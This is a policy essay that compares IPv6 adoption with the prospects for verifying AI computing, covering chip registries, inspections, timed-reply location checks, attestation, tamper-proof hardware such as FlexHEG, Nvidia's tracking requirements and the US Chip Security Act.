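In 2022 Huston thought the move to IPv6 was nearing its end, but by 2024 he had changed his mind and doubted that finishing it mattered much. The internet's designers assumed that each device would have its own permanent address, so that any device could contact any other. Today most people use a few large services, which keep copies of their content close to the user. The domain name identifies the service and the certificate proves who runs it, while the address has become a temporary label for a connection. Huston asks why anyone should pay to restore a unique address for each device when the internet has worked without one for thirty years. He points to the United States, where the share of users with IPv6 barely changed between mid-2019 and 2024.

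One of Huston's readers objected that the internet is "*not* working". The reader argued that address sharing has made it hard to run anything except websites on large companies' platforms, because ordinary users can't connect to each other directly. Huston partly shared the disappointment but replied that companies had produced this result by responding to what they thought customers wanted, and that nobody was in a position to reverse it. The objection is a good reason to want IPv6, but it doesn't give a provider a reason to pay for it, since most of the provider's customers never try to run a server.

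Supporters of IPv6 read the same history as a success. APNIC's April 2026 article rejects the idea that the slow climb to 50% was a failure. It argues that companies that had invested heavily in IPv4 sensibly used what they had paid for, while new ones chose IPv6 where it was cheaper. It also says that people who think IPv4 is working fine overlook how complicated NAT has made it. Döring's *Commentary on IPv6 slowdowns* weighs Huston's case and likewise advises network operators to go ahead with IPv6.

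The two sides disagree mainly about whether adoption by some websites and providers will now lead others to follow. If it does, growth should speed up, but so far it has not. A reader of APNIC's article calculated that since 2018 both Google's and APNIC's figures have risen in nearly a straight line, by about 10 percentage points every three years. Growth was fastest before then, at about 5 points a year. At the pace since 2018, APNIC's 42% would reach 100% in about 2043, close to the 2045 date that Huston got in 2024 by extending the trend.

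This favours Huston's reading, and so does the small saving in the worked example. But the straight line is the sum of national jumps at different times, such as India's in 2017 and China's 22-point rise in two years. A few more decisions by companies the size of Jio could make it steeper. Providers still couldn't switch IPv4 off until websites and mail servers also adopted IPv6, which is the slower half of the job.

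## What would have to be installed to verify AI computing

A government that wants to verify AI computing can buy only part of what it needs, whereas an internet provider can already buy everything it needs to adopt IPv6. Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately, and new firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, could make many existing chips show roughly where they are. But nobody yet sells hardware that could reliably show a rival state what a chip has been computing.

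The cheaper mechanisms mostly verify narrower claims than the expensive ones. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) separates checks on where a chip is, who acquires or rents it, and what they use it for. An export rule may need only the first two, but a limit on training needs the third.

| Mechanism | What it can show | What must be installed, and by whom | Readiness in December 2026 |
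|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Who should have each chip, and where | A database run by a regulator, with reports from sellers and owners | Possible now |
| Inspection | That listed chips are at a site | Nothing on the chip, but the owner must admit inspectors | Possible now |
| Timed replies | That a chip is within some distance of a server | Firmware from the chip designer, and a network of servers | Demonstrated, with early commercial use |
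| Attestation | That a genuine chip is running particular software | Nothing new on chips that have the feature, but the owner must turn it on | On sale, but weak against a determined state |
| Separate monitoring equipment | Whether a data centre's activity fits its declared work | Meters, network devices and trusted computers, agreed by owner and inspector | Parts exist, but the combination needs research |
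| Tamper-proof hardware | What a chip has computed, even if its owner is hostile | New hardware in or around the chip, from its designer or manufacturer | Proposed designs |

### Lists and inspectors

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, its buyer and the site where it should be. Mobile networks already do something similar. Every phone sends a unique number when it joins a network, and the network can block phones whose numbers are listed as stolen. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes this comparison. But a phone is useless without a network, whereas an AI chip can work in a building that no regulator knows about. A registry alone therefore can't confirm that its records are true.

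The list would also be hard to keep up to date. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. The think tank CNAS (2025) suggested that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of owner.

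The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* (March 2026) recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, since many data centres don't train AI and relatively few companies make the chips. MIRI is a nonprofit that believes powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. The summary covers a longer paper by MIRI researchers Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart on how states could check an agreement to halt or limit AI development.

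In-person inspection needs no new technology, and MIRI considers it the mechanism closest to ready. Inspectors could count chips, look for signs of tampering, audit security and leave cameras behind, under an arrangement like the START treaties on nuclear weapons.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a company should have 10,000 chips at a site and has secretly moved 5% of them. If inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random from the registry and ask to see those chips, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 1% are missing, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. Without a registry of which chips should be there, inspectors can only count what the owner shows them. Even with one, the check doesn't show whether the chips stay at the site afterward.

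The main cost of on-site visits is staff and travel, and Avellar recommends them only for high-risk exports. The US government has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar doubts that even this would fully close the bureau's resource gap. A video tour directed by an auditor is cheaper, but the owner can stage it, and AI can now generate convincing footage.

### How a timed reply limits where a chip can be

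Ping-based location verification uses a chip's reply time to limit how far away it can be, since no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The server times the exchange and checks the signature to confirm which chip replied. The chip cannot prepare its answer in advance because the number is new each time.

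Suppose the reply arrives after 8 milliseconds. The signal had to go there and back, so it spent at most 4 milliseconds on each leg. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip is no more than 1,200 km from the server. In optical fibre, light covers only about 200 km per millisecond, which lowers the limit to about 800 km. The chip is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and every device on the route adds a delay. The 1,200 km limit is safer because it assumes nothing about the network.

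A limit of 1,200 km is enough for some purposes. Hainan, China's large southern island, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so if a chip's genuine reply reaches a server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Hainan or anywhere in China farther away. A second server narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of both.

The method is much weaker near a border. A server next door to a data centre would need a reply in under 0.7 milliseconds to show that the data centre is on the right side of a border 100 km away. IAPS estimates that timing can locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the network. GPS can be accurate to within 3 metres, and mobile phone masts and Wi-Fi to within 50 metres. But GPS signals are easy to fake and may not reach inside a data centre, and IAPS considers neither GPS nor masts and Wi-Fi secure enough to rely on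 alone. Timing is less precise but harder to fake, which matters more when the owner has a reason to lie.

A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away. A chip that replies after 100 milliseconds could be anywhere within 15,000 km, which covers most of the world. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that the vagueness of such a result could alert regulators to tampering.

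A missed check could also mean a bad connection. Suppose a regulator tracks a million chips and 1% of them miss a monthly check for innocent reasons. That produces 10,000 alarms a month, far more than BIS could investigate one by one. Repeating the checks would remove many of these alarms, but if a company's firewall blocks the signal, thousands of chips will fail every time. Regulators would probably have to sort alarms by site or buyer. IAPS likewise expects them to monitor groups of chips with something in common.

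The chip also has to be switched on. Avellar notes that timed replies reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when many diversions probably happen.

### What today's chips can do

Companies already use timed signals to check which country holds their data, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Genuine replies are hard to tell from fake ones, so the chip needs a key. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia H100s. AI Frontiers says the chips already have the necessary communication hardware, so the owner would need only a firmware update.

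Nvidia has built its own software to estimate a chip's location. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*, which relays a Reuters report, the software is optional and relies on the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. It is part of a service that lets data-centre operators monitor the health and inventory of their chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* says Nvidia expected to offer the location feature first for its Blackwell generation.

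Nvidia says its free monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, runs on more than 100,000 data-centre chips (AiSeek, *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan*, 2026). On 30 November 2026, it said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Even if each of those 100,000 chips had the computing power of three H100s, together they would be less than 2% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated were in operation at the end of 2025.

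A reply's security depends on which part of the chip signs it. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critique from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, summarises the options that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) considered.

| Where the signing happens | Security | Works on chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Lowest | Yes |
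| Firmware | Middle | Yes, if the chip has a suitable protected area |
| New hardware | Highest | No |

CSET recommends firmware. R Street calls this the least bad choice, but firmware can reach chips already in use, which is an advantage over a better mechanism that protects only future chips. Some chips under export controls lack the protected area that the firmware method needs, so some older chips would be harder to cover than others.

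### CSET's verdict and the cost

The most thorough assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It covers visits by inspectors, chips sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip electronically, and judges whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and timed replies, one of the electronic methods, meet all four criteria. All the others fall short on security, including the video tours that Avellar lists as a cheaper option.

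Feldgoise and colleagues then compared the two remaining options, visits and timed replies, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. A simulation is only as good as its assumptions, but a result that holds across so many combinations of them is unlikely to depend on one bad guess. Inspectors are still needed, because a missing reply is only a lead that someone has to check in person. CSET therefore recommends a central system of timed replies, with visits to follow up suspicious results.

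Under its plan, companies would first choose their own methods, and BIS could later require whichever had worked best. One organisation would track where every chip should be, even after it had changed owners several times. A certified third party would run the servers, so that neither the chip designer nor the owner would be checking itself. Certificate authorities are similarly independent in HTTPS.

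CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". That sounds very different from the IAPS estimate two years earlier, in which timed replies would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The gap is partly due to scope, since IAPS was pricing a simple software system and considered it much easier to show that chips are outside restricted countries than to locate any chip anywhere. According to R Street, CSET's network would need between 39 and 500 servers. Spread over four years, $1 million would provide about $6,400 per server per year for 39 servers, but only $500 for 500. The larger amount might rent a secure machine with little left for staff, while the smaller would hardly cover the rent.

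So the IAPS figure is best read as the price of a basic service, excluding the registry, the investigators and the engineering time at each chip company. The full system could cost many times more and still be cheap compared with the value of smuggled chips. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At an assumed $25,000 each, those chips were worth about $11 billion. A system that cost $50 million a year would be under 1% of that, but it would take a ninth of the budget requested for BIS.

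Whether location verification would be worth the money depends on how much smuggling it would stop, and Feldgoise says nobody can know how much it would deter. CSET expects it to produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that it has serious shortcomings that "have received insufficient attention to date".

A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. A company in a restricted country can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the chips will correctly report that they are in Malaysia. Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers it illogical to restrict chip sales while leaving remote access open. It also discusses a bill that could lead to rules requiring cloud companies to check their customers, much as banks do. Those checks involve company records and identity documents, and timing measurements can't replace them.

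R Street objects that tracking would make the chips less secure. The protected area exists to guard customers' data, and R Street argues that giving it a path to the network would defeat its purpose. It also worries that attackers could flood or manipulate the servers. The first danger is real, because a mistake in firmware this sensitive could affect every customer, but R Street overstates it. Protected areas already produce signed reports for outsiders, and signing one more random number doesn't have to expose any customer data. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that software experts think location checks are possible without weakening a chip's security.

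The danger from attacks on the servers depends on what happens when a check fails. IAPS describes region locking, in which a chip stops working or slows down if nobody can confirm its location. An attack on the servers could then shut down compliant data centres. If a failed check only alerts an investigator, the same attack wastes some staff time. DNSSEC operators learned how much harm blocking by default does, which is a good reason to begin with alerts.

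### Attestation and confidential computing

*Attestation* is a signed report from a chip about its identity, its state or the software it is running. The designer gives each chip a secret key and certifies the matching public one. When the chip starts, it calculates a short fingerprint of its firmware and settings. To request a report, a verifier sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs together with the fingerprint. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. If anyone has changed the firmware, the fingerprint no longer matches.

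Some AI chips combine attestation with *confidential computing*, which keeps data in a protected area so that even the company running the machine cannot read it. A hospital that wanted to process patient records on rented chips could first request an attestation, then send the records only if the report showed that the protection was on. Nvidia already sells this feature, and it is the most advanced mechanism that a data-centre owner can adopt without waiting for new hardware.

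It works well for showing that something happened. Suppose two countries agree that each may test the other's AI models for dangerous abilities. The owner does not want to hand over the model, and the tester fears being given a weaker version than the one in use. MIRI suggests a test much like the exchange Harack proposes, but run in a protected area that can also confirm the model is the one the owner trained or deployed.

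Showing that something did not happen is much harder than showing that it did. An attestation that a chip ran an approved test on Tuesday doesn't show what the chip ran on Wednesday, or what the owner's other chips ran. To verify a ban on large training runs, inspectors would need reports that cover all the relevant chips all the time, which again requires a complete registry. Confidential computing can make verification harder, because the same protection that hides patient records from a cloud company also hides forbidden work.

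The reports are also trustworthy only if the chip's key stays secret. MIRI points out that today's chips were not built to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access from copying the key, and anyone with the key could sign false reports. Harack likewise would not rely on current chips to protect state secrets. Timed replies have the same weakness because they use the same kind of key.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying a chip by the physical peculiarities of its hardware, since these are not stored anywhere an attacker could read. In small tests, the method recognised previously fingerprinted chips with up to 100% accuracy. Real use would be far more demanding. If any two chips had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being similar enough to be mistaken for each other, each chip in a population of a million could be mistaken for about 100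 others.

### Monitoring equipment in the data centre

Inspectors who do not trust the chip can monitor it from outside. MIRI describes three ways to do this, all meant to reveal whether a data centre that claims only to run finished models is secretly training new ones.

In one approach, the data centre keeps a log of what its chips do, and inspectors audit it later. The log has to account for all of the chips' time, because otherwise the owner can leave out the forbidden work.

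Inspectors can check whether the log is true by re-running some of the logged work. Suppose they pick 1% of the entries at random and repeat them on computers that both sides trust. If the owner has disguised a training run as 300 entries for other work, the chance of picking at least one is 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A large training run takes weeks and would fill many entries, so it is much easier to catch than a brief experiment. But repeating 1% of the work takes about 1% as much computing power, so a data centre with 100,000 chips would need a trusted cluster of roughly 1,000 similar chips, which somebody has to buy and guard. The cluster would also need access to the owner's code and models, so the owner has to be confident that only the result can leave it.

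The third approach classifies the work by measuring power use and network traffic, without seeing any code. Large-scale training has a recognisable pattern because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. Power and traffic meters are ordinary products. If inspectors can first observe samples of permitted work, they learn what normal activity looks like at that site.

The same need for communication suggests that equipment could limit training by capping connection speeds. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, each two bytes long, across two buildings. If the buildings swap a full set of updates at every step, they must send 16 trillion bits. A connection of 10 trillion bits per second does this in 1.6 seconds, but one of 10 billion takes almost 27 minutes. A device that capped the connection at the lower speed would make this kind of training impractically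 slow but leave plenty of capacity for sending answers to customers.

However, developers keep finding ways to train with less communication, for ordinary commercial reasons, so a cap that is safe today may be too generous in two years. MIRI says that indirect methods in general are hard to make reliable against someone trying to defeat them. These methods would be more useful between parties who mostly comply and want to reassure each other.

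The two sides must also agree on the equipment. The owner will worry that a device on its network could steal secrets, and the inspectors will worry that the owner has altered it. Both would need to examine the design and perhaps pick units at random from a shared stock. With chip cards, a shop owner could buy any certified terminal, so nobody had to solve this problem.

### Hardware the owner cannot secretly change

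A *tamper-evident* device shows that someone has opened it, like the seal on a jar. It suits places that inspectors visit often, since the evidence is useful only if somebody sees it in time. A *tamper-proof* device is supposed to stop the intruder, for example by erasing its keys when it detects tampering. Banks have long protected their keys with small computers built this way. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it uses around a kilowatt of power, needs constant cooling and has very fast connections to other chips.

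The most ambitious proposal is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). It is a *hardware-enabled mechanism*, a function in or attached to an AI chip that reports on its use or limits it. A separate secure processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. It would monitor the instructions and data entering and leaving the chip, check them against agreed rules, and report or block any violations. The design would be open to inspection, and the parties could later agree on new rules without replacing the hardware.

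In principle, a processor that monitors the AI chip could verify a limit on training without showing anyone the model. It could, for instance, add up the calculations in a single training run and report only whether the total was below the limit. MIRI notes that the monitor does less demanding work than the AI chip, so a secure one could be easier to make. It would still have to withstand years in the possession of a state that wanted to defeat it, and identify without error which calculations count as training. In March 2026, MIRI still described it as a proposed design.

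Another possibility is to sell chips that can run finished models but cannot train new ones. Several companies already make chips specialised for running models. MIRI expects that these would handle large-scale training inefficiently, if at all, but warns that a determined state might use them anyway. A chip that had to pass verification would need to be designed to prevent training. Buyers would also have to accept hardware that does less than a rival's.

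### Using people where the hardware is missing

Inspectors can make up for some of what the hardware lacks. A camera watching the racks can show that nobody has opened a chip, which partly replaces a tamper-proof enclosure. A guard at the door can make sure that chips listed for a site stay there, which makes a stolen key less useful for faking a chip's location. According to MIRI's comparison, inspections could begin almost immediately but require a closer and more detailed agreement, while secure chips would reduce the need for access but first require better protection against tampering.

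Heim (2025) and co-authors studied how states could oversee AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips without exposing the projects' secrets. Their scheme also combines people with hardware, in six layers. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. They think states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI this way, but much of the technology still has to be built and tested against attacks.

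Using several layers allows each to be imperfect. If each of the six had an even chance of detecting a violation, and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it once in 64 times. In practice, failures can be related. A stolen key could defeat both the location check and the attestation, and a government that intimidates whistleblowers may also obstruct inspectors. Layers that depend on different things are therefore more useful than extra versions of the same check.

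People are especially important for finding a data centre that nobody has declared, because equipment installed at known sites cannot detect it. An employee might report it, or the registry might show that thousands of chips left a factory but have no recorded arrival. Legacy chips may have no such record.

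## Who could make AI verification spread

Website owners who turn on HTTPS usually want its protection, but the operator of an AI chip may be the party inspectors hope to catch. Chip designers, and governments that issue export licences, could probably bring verification to most operators that have nothing to hide, but they have little influence over smugglers or states that make their own chips.

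### Operators who don't want to be checked

In the four-number formula, an unwilling operator has a negative *s* because being checked harms it. Suppose verification costs nothing to install. A hospital loses nothing by reporting where its chips are. A cloud company loses 2 because its customers value privacy, and a company that secretly resells chips to banned buyers loses 100 because its business would end. A faster export licence worth 5 would persuade the hospital and the cloud company, but the reseller would join only if it could cheat.

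Voluntary adoption brings in the operators who least need checking. When HTTPS coverage levelled off, Google found that many of the companies still using HTTP had given the issue no thought. But the last unverified AI chips would include those whose owners had the strongest reasons to avoid verification, so verifying 95% of chips could still miss every violator.

High coverage still helps, because it makes a failure to report more suspicious. Suppose one operator in a thousand is breaking the rules and never reports. If only 20% of the honest operators report, inspectors have to visit about 800 non-reporting operators for each violator they find. If 99% report, they have to visit only 11. Getting the willing majority to report is therefore worthwhile, as long as somebody follows up on the rest and violators can't send false reports.

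Content credentials, which are already in use, depend on the same effect. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the standard. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of a picture's origin and edits. Some AI image generators attach one marking the picture as AI-made. As long as most genuine photographs carry no record, a missing one is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. If 95% of genuine photographs carried one, a fake would be 20 times as likely as a genuine photograph to lack it. Many websites strip the record when someone uploads a picture, which keeps the share of photographs with records low. A person who wants to deceive can also delete the AI label or use a generator that never adds one.

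### Chip designers as gatekeepers

Nvidia has a stronger hold over its customers than Google had over website owners in 2015, because more companies want its best chips than it can supply. Specialist AI cloud companies must now give Nvidia lists of their customers before it allocates them chips, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia can also take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

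Chrome had to keep its warnings mild while most of the web was unencrypted, because stronger ones might have driven users away. Nvidia, by contrast, can turn away a buyer that refuses monitoring and sell the same chips to the next company in the queue. That power will shrink if supply catches up with demand.

Nvidia was slow to use it for location tracking. Its software was optional when it came out in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Nvidia announced its requirement for foreign cloud companies only the day before House members questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about national security. The timing suggests that political pressure mattered more than customer demand. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*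 (2026).

A chip designer can also lose control of a chip after the first sale. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, allegedly diverted chips to China. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). McGuire sees the case as a warning against leaving export enforcement to private companies. A browser checks a site's certificate whenever it opens a new secure connection, even if the site has changed owners. A chip designer can make similar repeated checks only if the chip keeps reporting after each resale.

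The new requirement doesn't apply to the five American companies that own most AI computing power. Two of them, Google and Amazon, also design some of the chips they run, so as gatekeepers for those chips they would be checking themselves.

Chinese chips are even harder to bring under verification, because Huawei and its customers don't need Nvidia's permission. American export policy makes this problem worse. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling its licensed H200 chips there, although it still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced ones last quarter. The United States may have good reasons to withhold chips from China, but it can't use the chips it withholds to monitor Chinese computing.

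Other gatekeepers are earlier in the supply chain. The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China by the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. That could reduce the number of chips China makes, but only the Chinese government could order that those chips include a reporting function.

### Making someone pay for missing chips

Cardholders complain about counterfeit payments, but nobody involved in a chip diversion has a reason to complain, because the seller has been paid and the buyer has the chips. A fine for each diverted chip can therefore discourage sellers from looking for diversions.

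Suppose a seller exports 10,000 chips, buyers divert 2% of them, and the government fines the seller $50,000 for each diversion it discovers. Without tracking, the government discovers 5% of the 200 diversions, and the seller pays $500,000. With tracking, it discovers 80% and the seller pays $8 million, so installing the tracking costs the seller an extra $7.5 million in fines.

A rule modelled on the one for chip cards would avoid this by fining sellers only for chips they sold without working tracking. A seller that installed tracking and promptly reported any missing chips would pay nothing, just as a shop with a chip terminal usually doesn't pay for counterfeit card fraud.

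Another option is a deposit, which the buyer gets back after, say, three years of successful checks. If a chip stops responding, the buyer loses the deposit, and nobody has to prove where the chip went. The deposit deters smuggling only if it exceeds the smuggler's profit, so it would be expensive for honest buyers too. At $10,000 per chip, a company that bought 10,000 chips would have $100 million tied up.

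Chip smuggling already carries criminal penalties. The Department of Justice has prosecuted smuggling rings over Nvidia chips worth more than $160 million, according to American Bazaar. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Law, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Prosecution hasn't ended the trade. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were still getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

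Liability is even less suited to an AI catastrophe, which would be too rare to learn from and would cause more damage than any company could pay for. Penalties would have to apply to frequent and visible violations instead, such as a missed report or an unregistered data centre.

### Giving the tools away

Nvidia's monitoring software was free and open-source when the company announced the requirement, but few of the world's AI chips were running it. Most of the web likewise stayed unencrypted when StartCom offered free certificates, though Nvidia's software had been out for only about a year. The price of such software matters little to an owner who pays tens of thousands of dollars for each chip.

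Chip designers would probably achieve more by shipping firmware with location reporting turned on by default. Operators who didn't care either way would leave it on, as small website owners did when their hosts enabled HTTPS. The designers would also need to know when an operator turned it off, because otherwise the operators it is most important to verify could stop reporting unnoticed.

Public money is better spent on the parts that no single buyer would pay for. Governments could fund the servers that measure how quickly chips reply, much as sponsors funded Let's Encrypt. They could also fund research on tamper-proof hardware, which would benefit every country that fears a rival's training runs but would earn little for the company that developed it. If the United States alone paid for the design, China would have good reason to distrust it, so joint funding and a published design would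 be worth some delay.

### What an operator could gain

An operator may agree to checks if doing so helps it get chips. Since November 2026, American rules have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the company would install Nvidia's software if promising to do so helped it get approval.

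The incentive can be very large. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia is waiting for 10,000 chips that it could rent out for $2 an hour each, 80% of the time. Each month of delay costs it about $11.7 million in revenue. Verification that cost $1 million to install would pay for itself if it shortened the wait by three days. But the offer works only while unverified buyers wait longer, so it depends on the licence requirement staying in force. It also has no effect on an operator that buys Chinese chips.

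The same rules limit remote access. Faisal reports that an overseas data centre needs a licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, and that those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. An H100 scores about 15,800 points on the scale used in American export rules, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Location reports can't show whether a data centre has exceeded it.

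Attestation can protect AI developers against theft, which gives them a reason to use it without government involvement. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model. A developer that rents chips in another company's data centre can withhold the weights from chips that fail attestation. The developer benefits immediately, even if nobody else does this, as administrators did with SSH.

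This could spread the necessary hardware without spreading verification, because the signed reports go to the developer, who has no duty to show them to an inspector. The result would be like a domain whose owner signs it but whose visitors never check the signatures. A government could partly fix this by requiring, as a condition of an export licence, that inspectors also receive the reports.

### The Chip Security Act

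The Chip Security Act is the most advanced attempt to make location verification compulsory. It would order the US Department of Commerce to require a security mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment.

The committee's version gives the government more time than the bill introduced in May 2025. The table follows the comparison in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger with no legal training who quotes the text at length.

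| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Duty to report chips that nobody can confirm, and tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Assessment of enhanced mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Requirement to use enhanced mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce judges them appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

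If the March version became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027 and enhanced ones could arrive as late as December 2030. The enhanced mechanisms might also never arrive, because the committee changed "shall" to "may", so Rehman's worst case of about four years is too optimistic. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, which is plausible but unproven.

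The basic mechanism could also be weak. The text lets Commerce choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and requires only techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, companies' own statements and timed signals as the options. Commerce could therefore obey the law with a method that fails CSET's security test.

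Rehman objects to the text's description of inspections as "periodic", because owners who know the date can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive, and wants at least some visits to be random or at very short notice. The objection is strongest for a treaty that limits what a data centre may do. It is weaker for this bill, because an owner would have to bring missing chips back, which is harder if they are in China. But advance notice would still give a smuggler time to borrow chips for a day or install dummies with copied serial numbers.

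The reporting duty is better designed. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of a prohibited country, and a reasonable time for repairs had passed, someone would have to tell BIS, the export-control bureau. The duty would apply even if BIS had not discovered a diversion, so it avoids rewarding companies that don't look for one.

Another clause would allow, but not require, Commerce to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could help verify a later treaty. Requiring it would cost little compared with new hardware, and officials would struggle to reconstruct the information years later. Even then, the bill wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States, so by itself it couldn't support a limit on training.

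The bill's route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By July 2026, Senate negotiators planned to add the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act to it, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

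Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that they expected to release the text within days. On 5 December the Council on Foreign Relations still called the three measures likely to pass by the end of the year. The final text appears not to have come out by then, so the March deadlines may change. The measures could also be dropped entirely, as the Gain AI Act was in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

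### Infeasibility, back doors and lost sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The bill's sponsors had said from the start that the technology existed.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives agreed with the sponsors in private. He told MIT Technology Review that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about his account. Foster also has an interest in the bill's success.

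Nvidia's later actions are better evidence. It plans to require its customers to use location software, so it can hardly consider basic tracking infeasible. That doesn't prove that tracking is precise or hard to cheat. According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts the accuracy of tracking at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Singapore from China but not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait. The association may also be right about smaller chip companies, which would have to build what Nvidia already has.

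The security objection is that any new way into a chip could become a back door. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should not have any, because hackers would exploit them. China's main cybersecurity regulator had already asked Nvidia whether its products contained back doors.

A function that only signs a location report is much less dangerous than one that can turn a chip off. Nvidia now requires location reports, so if they counted as a back door, Nvidia would be requiring one. The back-door objection will become stronger if Congress goes further. Foster plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. The licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect, which would carry the same danger as region locking.

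The industry's supporters also worry about sales. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, argues that lawmakers should protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. Rudometkin told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced a new layer of compliance, and that the rules risked "vilifying an entire region".

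Delays do harm honest buyers, but they come mainly from licensing, and reliable location reports could shorten them. Nvidia should lose few sales to tracking for now. While demand exceeds supply, a chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to a smuggler's front company goes to another customer. If supply becomes plentiful, lost sales to smugglers will reduce Nvidia's revenue, and buyers who dislike tracking will find it easier to buy elsewhere. The industry would then have more reason to resist tracking, so there is a case for settling the rules during the shortage.

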